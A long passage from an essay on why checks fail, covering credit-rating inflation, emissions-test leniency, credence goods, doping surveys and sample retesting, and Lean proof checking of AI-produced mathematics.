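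In April 2007 an analyst at one of the main credit rating agencies wrote in an email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it." Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) use this remark in *The Credit Ratings Game* to introduce a model of the agencies' incentives. In the model, an agency studies an investment, decides whether it looks good or bad, and shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. No issuer will pay to publish a bad rating, so the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one.

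If the agency calls a bad-looking investment good and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating when its fee is larger than

(chance that its analysis is right) × (chance that a bad investment defaults) × (value of its reputation).

The rating agency makes the same calculation as the audit firm, except that its chance of exposure is the chance that its analysis is right multiplied by the chance that a bad investment defaults. Suppose the fee is $1 million, the agency's reputation is worth $10 million and its analysis is right 90% of the time. If 20% of bad investments default, a false rating costs the agency an average of $1.8 million, which is more than the fee, so it tells the truth. In a boom, when perhaps only 5% default, the average cost falls to $450,000 and the agency inflates the rating.

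An inflated rating is worth paying for only if it fools someone. Bolton and colleagues assume that some investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and gain little from checking. They argue that such investors are more common in booms, which gives agencies a second reason to inflate ratings then.

Even when every agency is honest, issuers can also mislead investors by asking two agencies for a rating and publishing only the better one, just as a producer can show only its best test result. Bolton and colleagues find that this shopping often makes two agencies worse for the market than one, even though two honest opinions contain more information.

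They suggest that issuers pay before they see the rating, which would remove the reason to inflate it, and that agencies publish every rating an issuer requests, which would prevent shopping. But an agency that is paid whatever it concludes has less reason to do careful analysis.

### Two departments of one agency

The email about cows is weak evidence of what agencies generally did. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) points out that American regulators examined more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. Griffin and Tang instead studied how one large agency rated 916 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices. The safest slice is the last to lose money when borrowers default, and the bank wants as much of the pool as possible rated AAA.

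The agency had a computer model for deciding how large the AAA slice could be, but analysts could depart from it. In 84% of cases they made the slice larger, and the average adjustment added about 12% of the pool. They added the most to CDOs that did badly in the model. In the lowest fifth, the model supported an average AAA slice of 43% of the pool, and the analysts raised it to 69%.

CDOs with larger analyst adjustments later suffered more downgrades. Departing from a model can be good judgement, since models leave things out, but if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes, their adjustments should not have made the ratings less reliable.

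Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* comes closer to isolating the effect of the incentive. A large agency had one department that issued ratings and dealt with the banks, and another that monitored the securities afterwards. Both used the same model but chose their own inputs. For 355 CDOs that both departments assessed within six months, the monitoring department judged the underlying assets at least one grade worse in 37% of cases and at least one grade better in 10%. It also assumed the assets were more likely to default together, which makes the AAA slice riskier.

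The monitors were more accurate than the ratings department. CDOs were more likely to be downgraded when the monitors had assumed a higher risk of joint defaults than the department had. With the monitors' figures, about a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA slice that failed the agency's own test, but the agency had not downgraded those slices by the time of the monitors' first report.

The most natural explanation for the gap is that the ratings department wanted the banks' business. Both departments shared the agency's reputation, so concern for it should have affected them similarly. The monitors always assessed a CDO after the ratings department did, so they might have known more, but the gap also appeared in CDOs whose pools were nearly complete at the first rating and in those issued before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007. The monitors might also have been better analysts,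 but Griffin and Tang note the common view that the ratings department had more staff and higher pay.

### What happens when rivals arrive

Politicians and regulators have often called for more competition among rating agencies. Competition usually helps whoever chooses the product, and the issuer chooses the rating agency.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a rating agency that challenged the two dominant ones, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In industries where Fitch gained more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was small, companies that S&P considered risky were 7.7 times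 as likely to default within three years as those it considered safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was large.

Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others. This counts against the possibility that defaults in those industries were hard to predict anyway.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the result in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. After controlling for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. If they are right, Fitch's growth did not inflate ratings, and the weaker link between ratings and defaults needs another explanation. Evidence on government debt is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings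 after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

CDOs provide more direct evidence that agencies responded to each other. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that agencies adjusted their models' results upward when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA slices rated by both Moody's and S&P also defaulted more often than those rated by only one. If issuers had merely been shopping among honest agencies, slices that satisfied both should have been safer.

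### Garages that test their customers' cars

In New York, private garages test cars for emissions. The state fixes the price of the test, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can attract them by passing their cars. A loyal customer may then spend thousands of dollars there on repairs. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

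Across 28 million tests at 11,423 sites, each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, roughly one in 100 of the cars that would have failed now passed. The effect is tiny, but its pattern suggests cheating. It was larger for older models, whose results are easier to fake by erasing fault codes before the test, and it didn't appear at sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose.

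Inspectors usually earn an hourly wage, so they have little to gain personally from passing a car. Yet Bennett and colleagues cite evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new garage. As with the audit firms in Gujarat, leniency seems to depend more on the inspector's situation than on character.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many companies may test cars in each area. About half of the areas had only one. When a new competitor entered, older cars became nearly ten percentage points more likely to pass the combined emissions and safety inspection at the existing company's stations. The pass rate for the emissions part alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the share of cars failing it fell by about half.

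The increase was greatest where a company had previously faced no competition. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most drivers already had several garages to choose from. Once a driver can easily find one lenient garage, another makes little difference. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has many competitors, they found almost no effect there either.

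Pass rates in Chile began to rise at least six months before a new competitor opened. Companies knew it was coming about a year in advance, and Barahona and colleagues think the companies were building a reputation for easy passes while they still had every driver in the area as a customer. Air pollution rose by about 20% after the competitor opened, but I would treat this figure cautiously because the government mainly added competitors where the number of cars was growing.

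Drivers in an area with a single company still pay the station that tests them, but they have nowhere else to go. This suggests that the producer's freedom to leave does more damage than the payment. The Gujarat experiment couldn't show this because it changed both. Chile's government can cancel the contract of a company that cheats, but that threat didn't prevent the change once a competitor arrived. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area to one company or, failing that, assigning drivers to stations.

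### Verifiers who believe the work is sound

The calculations so far assume that verifiers know the truth and decide whether to report it. In 2006 Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman proposed a different explanation, which they called moral seduction. They argued that auditors seldom decide to lie. Because people tend to find evidence more convincing when it suits them, an auditor who depends on a client gradually adopts the client's favourable view of the accounts.

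If this is right, penalties deter less than a simple calculation of expected losses suggests. Suppose a client is worth $1 million to an audit firm, flawed accounts have a 20% chance of exposure, and exposure costs the firm $10 million. A firm that knows the accounts are flawed expects to lose $2 million by passing them, so it reports the flaw. But a firm that has persuaded itself there is only a 10% chance of a flaw expects to lose $200,000, so it passes the accounts to keep the client. The penalty would have to be above $50 million to change its decision.

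Duflo and colleagues cite earlier articles by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. They present the Gujarat experiment as a test of whether better incentives can overcome such ties.

The results count against the idea that nothing can. They also make self-deception an unlikely explanation for much of the false reporting in Gujarat. An auditor can't sincerely misread a measurement he never took, and the low prices suggest that auditors skipped many measurements. An honest bias also seems unlikely to put so many plants just below the limit.

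But the experiment doesn't refute moral seduction as an account of auditing in general. The new system cut the tie between auditor and plant as well as changing the incentives, so both accounts predict more accurate reports. The jump in accuracy when auditors began to be paid for it is better evidence for incentives, because their relationship with the plants didn't change then. Even so, a bonus for accuracy might also make a biased auditor more careful.

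Measuring pollution also leaves less room for self-deception than judging a company's accounts, because an instrument gives a number, while an auditor has to estimate how many customers will fail to pay their bills. The inputs to a CDO model also require judgment. Griffin and Tang's comparison shows that one department was more lenient, but its analysts may have believed their own figures.

Preventing producers from choosing their verifiers should help under either account. Larger penalties should work mainly on verifiers who know they are passing flawed work.

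### When reputation keeps a verifier honest

Verifiers often reply that they have to be strict, because nobody would pay for their approval if it meant nothing. Becker and Milbourn quote a 2007 analyst's report in which S&P claimed that "reputation is more important than revenues." This is a serious argument. Part of the $10 million the audit firm stands to lose is its reputation, and with a 20% chance of exposure, the threat is enough to deter leniency.

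For this to work, somebody has to expose the error and trace it to the verifier reasonably soon. Suppose people discover half of all false passes and blame the verifier for 40% of those. The firm then has a 20% chance of being penalized, so it is honest. If people blame it for only 10% of those, the chance falls to 5% and the firm passes the flawed work. Delay also weakens the deterrent. If the firm treats $1.10 next year as worth $1 now, a $10 million loss in ten years is equivalent to a loss of about $3.9 million today. A 20% chance of that loss has an expected cost of about $770,000, which is less than the client is worth.

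Credit ratings meet these conditions poorly. Defaults are rare and may come years after the rating, so Becker and Milbourn describe feedback on accuracy as slow and imprecise. A default also doesn't prove a rating was wrong. Suppose an agency claims that each of 100 bonds has a 1% chance of default, when the true chance is 3%. On average, three will default. But even if the agency were right, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more defaults, so investors couldn't be sure it had misled them. Real bonds are harder to judge because many default together in a recession, and the agency can blame the economy.

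Investors may also need ratings they no longer trust. Many pension funds can hold only bonds with high enough ratings, and regulators use ratings to decide how much capital insurers need. Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, but Bolton and colleagues note that no rating agency suffered anything similar after the financial crisis.

Competition can further weaken the incentive to protect a reputation by making future business less valuable. If new rivals halve what the audit firm would lose if exposed, from $10 million to $5 million, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest doubles from 10% to 20%. Becker and Milbourn offer this as one explanation for their results.

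Concern for reputation can also make a verifier lenient, depending on whose opinion it cares about. Investors want a strict rating agency, but the issuer chooses the agency. Chile's testing companies seem to have cared about their reputation too, and it led them to pass more cars. Producers sometimes want a strict verifier, for instance when they have good work to sell and need someone credible to vouch for it. Duflo and colleagues mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat, but this was not enough to make the ordinary audits reliable.

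The back-checks in Gujarat supplied the evidence that reputation had lacked. They gave each reading a one in five chance of a second measurement, usually within weeks, and linked any discrepancy to a particular auditor. The researchers announced no penalty for inaccuracy in the first year, yet auditors reported more pollution from the start, perhaps partly because they feared losing future work. The regulator could already revoke a dishonest auditor's licence, but it had seldom had independent readings to show which auditors were dishonest.

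## When the truth comes out late or never

In Gujarat, the researchers had to arrange a second measurement, but many products get one when people use them. A kettle that leaks goes back to the shop, and a bridge that can't carry its load eventually sags or falls. Even if the maker fooled an inspector, it still has to pay refunds or face an inquiry.

Using a product is in some ways a better check than inspecting it. Use tests every kettle instead of a sample, and it continues for years after inspection ends. But it reveals only the flaws that users notice. Volkswagen's customers drove their diesel cars every day without noticing the extra pollution, because it didn't affect how the cars drove.

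### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. She can judge a search good, such as a shirt, by examining it in the shop. She can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality she can't judge even after using them.

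A driver can tell whether her car works after a repair, but not whether it needed the repair. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were faulty. So if the driver thinks there is an even chance that her old brake shoes were fine, she should still think so after her car has stopped perfectly for a year.

Customers can learn a little more from later experience when an expert does too little. A toothache might mean that the dentist missed something at the last check-up, although a tooth that was healthy then can also start to hurt. Suppose that 4% of a careful dentist's patients get toothache within a year of a check-up, and 6% of a careless dentist's. If a patient starts out thinking her dentist is equally likely to be careful or careless, getting toothache that year should raise her estimate that the dentist is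 careless from 50% to only 60%. An insurer with records of 1,000 patients from each dentist would see about 40 with toothache from the careful dentist and 60 from the careless one, which is just about enough to tell the two apart.

### Customers who already knew the answer

Researchers who already know what the seller ought to do can measure cheating in these markets by posing as ordinary customers. For *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) took computers with a known fault to repair shops and told some of the shops that an insurer would pay. According to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*, this raised the cost of a repair by 80%. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and from charges for more working time than the repair took.

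Insured and uninsured customers knew equally little about the fault, so ignorance can't explain the difference between their bills. When Kerschbamer and colleagues surveyed repair shops, the main explanation was that insured customers are less likely to worry about the cost. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter call this kind of reaction second-degree moral hazard, meaning that sellers do more or charge more because they expect the customer not to mind. The 80% measures only the effect of insurance, so the shops may have overcharged uninsured customers too.

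Taxi drivers also respond to what a passenger can check. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013), people took taxis in Athens while posing as locals, Greeks from out of town or foreigners. A Greek visitor may not know the best route but presumably knows the fare system, while a foreigner may know neither. Drivers took passengers who didn't know the city on significantly longer detours. They were also about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill when the passenger didn't know the fare system. Whether the passenger seemed rich or poor made no apparent difference.

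The same taxi ride can therefore be a credence good for a foreigner and an experience good for an Athenian, who will recognise a detour as it happens. A navigation app can help the foreigner spot detours too.

A dentist checks the teeth and sells the treatment. For *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020) sent one test patient to 180 dentists in Switzerland. According to The Journalist's Resource, he had a superficial cavity, which Swiss guidelines say to recheck in a year rather than fill. Of the dentists, 28%, or about 50, recommended treatment he did not need.

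Some of the dentists who recommended unnecessary treatment may have sincerely believed the patient needed it, since some dentists are more cautious than others. But dentists with shorter waiting times were more likely to recommend it, which suggests that some were trying to fill empty appointments. The evidence is only suggestive, because Gottschalk and colleagues couldn't assign waiting times at random, and a dentist whom patients distrust will also have a short wait. In standard visits, dentists recommended unnecessary treatment less often when the patient appeared to have a higher social and economic status.

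Having more dentists nearby made no significant difference. Drivers in Chile could reward a lenient testing station because they knew which one had passed their car. Patients have more trouble rewarding an honest dentist because they can't easily tell who is honest.

In all three experiments, somebody established the truth before the sale. Doing so afterwards is often harder, because the work can destroy the evidence. A dentist who fills a healthy tooth drills away the part that would have shown it was healthy. If the patient has kept an earlier X-ray, another dentist can still check.

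### How many athletes dope

Doping in sport was a similar case for a long time. An athlete who uses a banned drug and passes the test looks the same as a clean one, and the race doesn't reveal the difference. But anti-doping authorities can keep the athlete's urine and test it again later.

*Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys*, by Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, estimates how much doping the tests miss. In 2011, the researchers surveyed athletes at the World Championships in Athletics and the Pan-Arab Games, using a method that lets people admit to doping without exposing themselves. Each athlete thought of somebody whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of a month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly doped in the past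 12 months. Nobody else could tell which question a "yes" referred to.

About 32.9% of the athletes should have received the harmless question, and half of those should have answered yes. These harmless answers make up about 16.4% of the total. The other 67.1% of athletes received the doping question, so the share who had doped is

(share of all answers that were yes − 0.164) / 0.671.

At the World Championships, about 45.7% of the answers were yes, which gives an estimate of roughly 44%. The estimate for the Pan-Arab Games was 57%. Drug tests were positive for only 0.5% of the athletes tested at the World Championships and 3.6% of those tested at the Pan-Arab Games.

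The fastest responders reported more doping than the rest, perhaps because they were tapping "yes" without reading the questions. Excluding them lowers the estimates to about 30% and 45%, which Ulrich and colleagues treat as minimums. They think most other kinds of misreporting would make the estimates too low, since dopers have more reason to lie than clean athletes.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports much lower estimates from a second survey at the same events. Athletes read five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and reported only how many were true. The resulting estimates of doping were 21.2% at the World Championships and 10.6% at the Pan-Arab Games. Petróczi had also worked on the original survey, but she and her co-authors warn against assuming that a higher estimate must be closer to the truth. Most other studies using indirect questions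 have put the figure between 0 and 25%.

In *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023) reply that many of those studies covered regional or national events, where doping may be less common. They also point out that only an estimated 8.6% of athletes in the second survey at the Pan-Arab Games used vitamins or other supplements, while the original survey and other research on elite athletes suggest about 70%. Athletes have little reason to hide supplement use, but in the second survey they had to keep a running total in their heads and may have lost count. When Ulrich and colleagues allowed for this, the second survey's data gave higher estimates of doping.

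| | World Championships | Pan-Arab Games |
|---|---|---|
| Positive drug tests | 2 of 440 (0.5%) | 24 of 670 (3.6%) |
| First survey | 43.6% | 57.1% |
| First survey, without the fastest responders | 30–31% | 45–49% |
| Second survey | 21.2% | 10.6% |
| Second survey, allowing for lost counts | 36.7% | 39.9% |

The result for supplements casts serious doubt on the lower estimates, though it doesn't establish that the higher ones are right. The dispute hardly affects the conclusion for the World Championships, where the tests caught about one doper in 100 if the first survey is right and about one in 50 if the second is. The range for the Pan-Arab Games is much wider, from about one in 16 to one in three.

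These figures are not error rates for the laboratories, because the surveys asked about a whole year, while a drug test can detect only what is still in the body. An athlete who trained on steroids in the spring and stopped in time could pass an accurate test in August.

### Testing the same urine years later

The International Olympic Committee (IOC) has stored all samples from the Summer Games since 2004 so that laboratories can retest them with better methods. The table combines figures from the IOC (2017), the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) and Wassong (2026), in *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*.

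| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Positive at the time | 6 | 7 |
| Samples re-analysed | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by re-analysis | 65 | 73 |

Wassong gives 54 violations for the Beijing re-tests, but the IOC lists 65 by name. If the IOC's figure is right, re-analysis exposed more than ten times as many dopers as the original tests did across the Beijing and London Games. Athletes lost 31 medals from London alone.

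Most of the London cases came from a test that did not exist in 2012. It detects traces of steroids that remain in urine long after the ones that earlier tests looked for have gone. Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results* that the athletes had timed their drug use so that the tests available during the Games would miss it. They couldn't time it to avoid a test that hadn't been invented. Producers usually learn what the check is and then prepare the evidence, but when samples are stored, an athlete has to hand over the urine first, and the laboratory can choose the test years later.

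Re-analysis still misses some doping. The later tests were positive for 2.7% of the London samples they covered, far below any of the survey estimates for 2011, even though the authorities had picked samples that seemed more likely to contain drugs. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues report that 90% of the positive samples from the 2004, 2008 and 2012 Games contained steroids. This may show what athletes were taking, but it also reflects what the new methods were good at finding. In 2017 the IOC was still hoping for better tests for blood transfusions and growth hormone.

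Each re-test also uses up urine that a better method might need later, so the IOC prefers to wait until near the legal deadline unless it has a particular reason to test early. Storing a sample doesn't help if the bottle contains someone else's urine. Nobody tested positive at the 1980 Moscow Games, and Kolliari-Turner and colleagues cite a former KGB officer and a former Soviet medallist who said people swapped samples there.

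### What a late verdict cannot repair

A late verdict is most useful when people can live with the harm in the meantime. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues found that when re-tests changed Olympic medals, the announcement came an average of 6.8 years after the Games. By then the rightful winners had missed their ceremony and whatever they might have earned as champions. One athlete received his gold medal nine years late, in an airport food court, which was unfair to him, but he did get it. Later findings about the cladding on Grenfell Tower can't do as much for the people who died there.

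Delay also lets the harm grow. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 faulty wall panels a year and the fault takes eight years to appear, about 8,000 have been installed before anyone knows to stop buying them. Builders can then avoid the panels in new buildings, but somebody still has to find and replace the ones already installed.

People must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. This is relatively easy with a stored sample, because it belongs to one athlete and contains traces of the drug. A bridge that collapses after thirty years may have had bad steel, but it may also have carried too much traffic or gone without repairs, so each party can blame the others.

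Even in sport, evidence of a scheme may not be enough to convict the people in it. Whistleblowers and journalists exposed widespread Russian doping around the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi. The IOC then had 311 samples re-tested, and 43 athletes faced charges. According to Wassong, 30 of them appealed successfully.

Finally, the producer has to be within reach. Re-tests of the London samples implicated one athlete who had already died, so the authorities could not bring a case. Stored samples could originally be used for eight years, and since 2015 the limit has been ten. Some cases end close to that limit or after it. In October 2026 the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* announced a ruling against a Belarusian wrestler over the 2016 Rio Games. A court can still take away a result after ten years, but a ban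 has little effect on an athlete who has retired.

This weakens the threat for anyone deciding whether to cheat. Athletes had known since 2004 that laboratories might re-test their samples, and two medallists from Beijing were caught that way within months of the 2008 Games. Yet re-tests later caught 28 medallists from the 2012 London Games. Such cases show that the prospect of losing a medal years later did not stop many medallists from doping. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues cite critics who go further and conclude that storing samples has little deterrent effect, but nobody can count the athletes who stayed clean for fear of a later test.

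## Which features are essential and which are incidental

The Olympic cases combine a motive to deceive, predictable tests and a truth that came out late, so we can't tell from them which of these features made checking fail.

A feature is necessary for failure if checking never fails without it, and sufficient if checking always fails with it. A single failure without the feature shows that it isn't necessary. Showing that it isn't sufficient requires a case where checking succeeded despite the feature, which a collection of failures doesn't include.

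### Comparing failures with successes

Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) shows how studying only successful cases can mislead. Scholars had noticed that the governments of unusually fast-growing developing countries, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had suppressed trade unions, and concluded that this helped the economy. Geddes looked at a much larger set of developing countries, including slow-growing ones, and found little relation between suppressing unions and growth.

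In *The Comparative Method* (1987), the sociologist Charles Ragin set out a way to compare a moderate number of cases, called qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher records whether each feature is present in each case, then groups cases with the same combination of features into one row of a truth table. If two rows differ in only one feature and have the same outcome, that feature made no difference in those cases.

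The table below does this for the five candidate features. A check counts as failed if it missed most of the flaws it was meant to catch. Where nobody could count the flaws, it counts as failed if serious ones regularly got past it. The truth counts as late if nobody independent of the check was likely to learn it within weeks.

| Motive to deceive | Producer supplies evidence | Sample | Verifier gains by passing | Truth late | Failed | Held |
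|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes | *BMJ* reviewers; journals in the simulation of competing laboratories | – |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Trials judged on the paper alone; Indonesian road audits | Formal proofs checked by computer |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Volkswagen's emissions tests | The test for two prime factors; probabilistically checkable proofs |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Company audits | – |
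| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Ratings of CDOs | – |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gujarat's ordinary pollution audits | – |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | – | Freeport's own drilling at Busang |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | No | – | Gujarat's reformed audits |

The table covers only eight of the 32 possible combinations, and some of its entries are debatable, but it shows that checking can fail without several of these features. The *BMJ*'s reviewers missed most of the errors although nobody was trying to deceive them, so a motive to deceive isn't necessary. They read whole papers and gained nothing by passing them, so neither sampling nor a verifier with a conflict of interest is necessary. Gujarat's ordinary auditors were supposed to take their own readings and still missed most violations, so checking can fail even when the evidence doesn't come from the producer.

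It is harder to judge whether late truth is essential. Every failure in the table involves it, but the same would be true of almost any list of known failures. Late truth alone isn't enough to make checking fail, because checks held in three of the combinations that include it.

Checking failed in all three combinations in which the verifier gains by passing the work. Capture is therefore the best candidate for a sufficient cause, though three is a small number. Even with capture, the failure can be partial. Company audits have all five features, yet auditors expose some frauds, and Gujarat's ordinary auditors reported about a third of violations.

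Two rows of the table contain both failures and successes. Ragin treats such contradictions as a sign that the table lacks an important feature. An invented medical trial and a formal proof can have the same five entries, but a journal may well publish the trial, while a false proof has almost no chance of passing. The missing feature is soundness, which cryptographers require of their procedures as a guarantee against false claims.

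### A proof from a producer nobody has to trust

In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, where the formula is made of clauses with three variables each. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, faster methods can reduce the exponent only by a constant factor, so every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

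OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent of roughly n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, explains the result.

Nobody will ever confirm the result by running the algorithm. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large. The algorithm is therefore an extreme credence good. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the result and supplied all the evidence for it.

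The evidence included a proof written in Lean, a program for checking mathematics. An author writes a theorem's statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and the kernel, a small part of Lean, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at this level, which in practice takes a computer.

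Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so a producer can't hide a mistake in a part that nobody reads. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, assumes that an attacker might bypass the rest of the software and write its files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad steps on its own.

Checking can also take far less effort than production. Hundreds of people contributed to Lean's mathematical library, but de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one checker gets through all of its roughly 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds.

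### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about powers of positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

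That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A slip that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the author had restricted the theorem to cases where c is smaller than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ could never equal cⁿ, because aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think the proof settled Fermat's problem.

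Szeider checked the Lean statement behind the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and published the result the day after OpenAI's announcement. The statement correctly expresses the intended claim, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's that still refutes the hypothesis. Expressing it correctly took some care because claims about running time are awkward to write in Lean. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives an example where a computer can obviously combine a few simple operations quickly, but proving this formally is very complicated.

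Other statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. According to Xena, the file that states it draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Somebody has to read those lines, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

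Sometimes the formal statement doesn't match the headline claim. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in 2026, and Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume so. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats such mismatches as a bigger worry than bugs in Lean.

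A written proof can also differ from the formal proof meant to confirm it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow. The Lean proof can then be valid without giving readers any assurance about the argument in the paper.

### When the checker has a bug

Even when a procedure is sound, the software that carries it out may have mistakes. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers, which he had produced with the help of AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that other people had written in a different programming language.

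The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that it exploited two unrelated bugs. The kernel never inspected one expression, and the old nanoda wrongly accepted expressions of that kind. Two checkers with unrelated bugs will seldom both miss the same honest mistake, but someone can write a single proof that exploits both bugs, much as a fraudster can arrange for a customer to confirm a false invoice.

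Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded that independent checkers add little, because he knew of no case where one had caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. De Moura partly answers this by reporting that, after the Collatz episode, an AI system specialised in security found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them.

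A false proof can also rely on an assumption that a careful reader would notice. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a tiny fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The proof assumed that the results of compiled code were correct, but the code had a bug. Lean can list everything a proof assumes, and the extra assumption appeared on that list.

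Lean now comes with a checker that has its own proof of consistency. Breitner, who supervised its creation, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that mathematicians turned to it in November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. Some trust is still needed, because Lean's ordinary kernel checked the consistency proof, and the compiler or other software beneath the new checker could have bugs. But an attacker would need to find a mistake in a much smaller area, and people can guard against such mistakes by running a second version written in another language.

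### Catching a lie by reading a few random places

The kernel reads everything, so its success doesn't show whether a checker can be equally safe reading only a sample. Ordinary sampling can easily miss a single flaw, such as the embezzler's one large false invoice. Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by requiring the producer to write the evidence in a form that spreads any falsehood widely.

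Suppose, for example, that a puzzle asks for 1,000 digits, each 0 or 1, that satisfy 1,000 rules. Each rule specifies whether the number of 1s in a particular group of the digits must be even or odd. A producer claims to have a solution, but none exists, and the best the producer can do is break only one rule.

The checker demands a table instead of the digits. For every possible group of digits, the table records whether the group contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The checker then combines a random selection of the rules into one rule about a larger group and checks it against the table's entry for that group. The combined rule is broken if an odd number of the selected rules are broken. If at least one of the 1,000 rules is broken, a random selection contains an odd number of broken rules half the time, so a single entry exposes the false claim with a probability of 50%. After 20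 readings, each with a new random selection, the chance of missing the falsehood is about one in a million.

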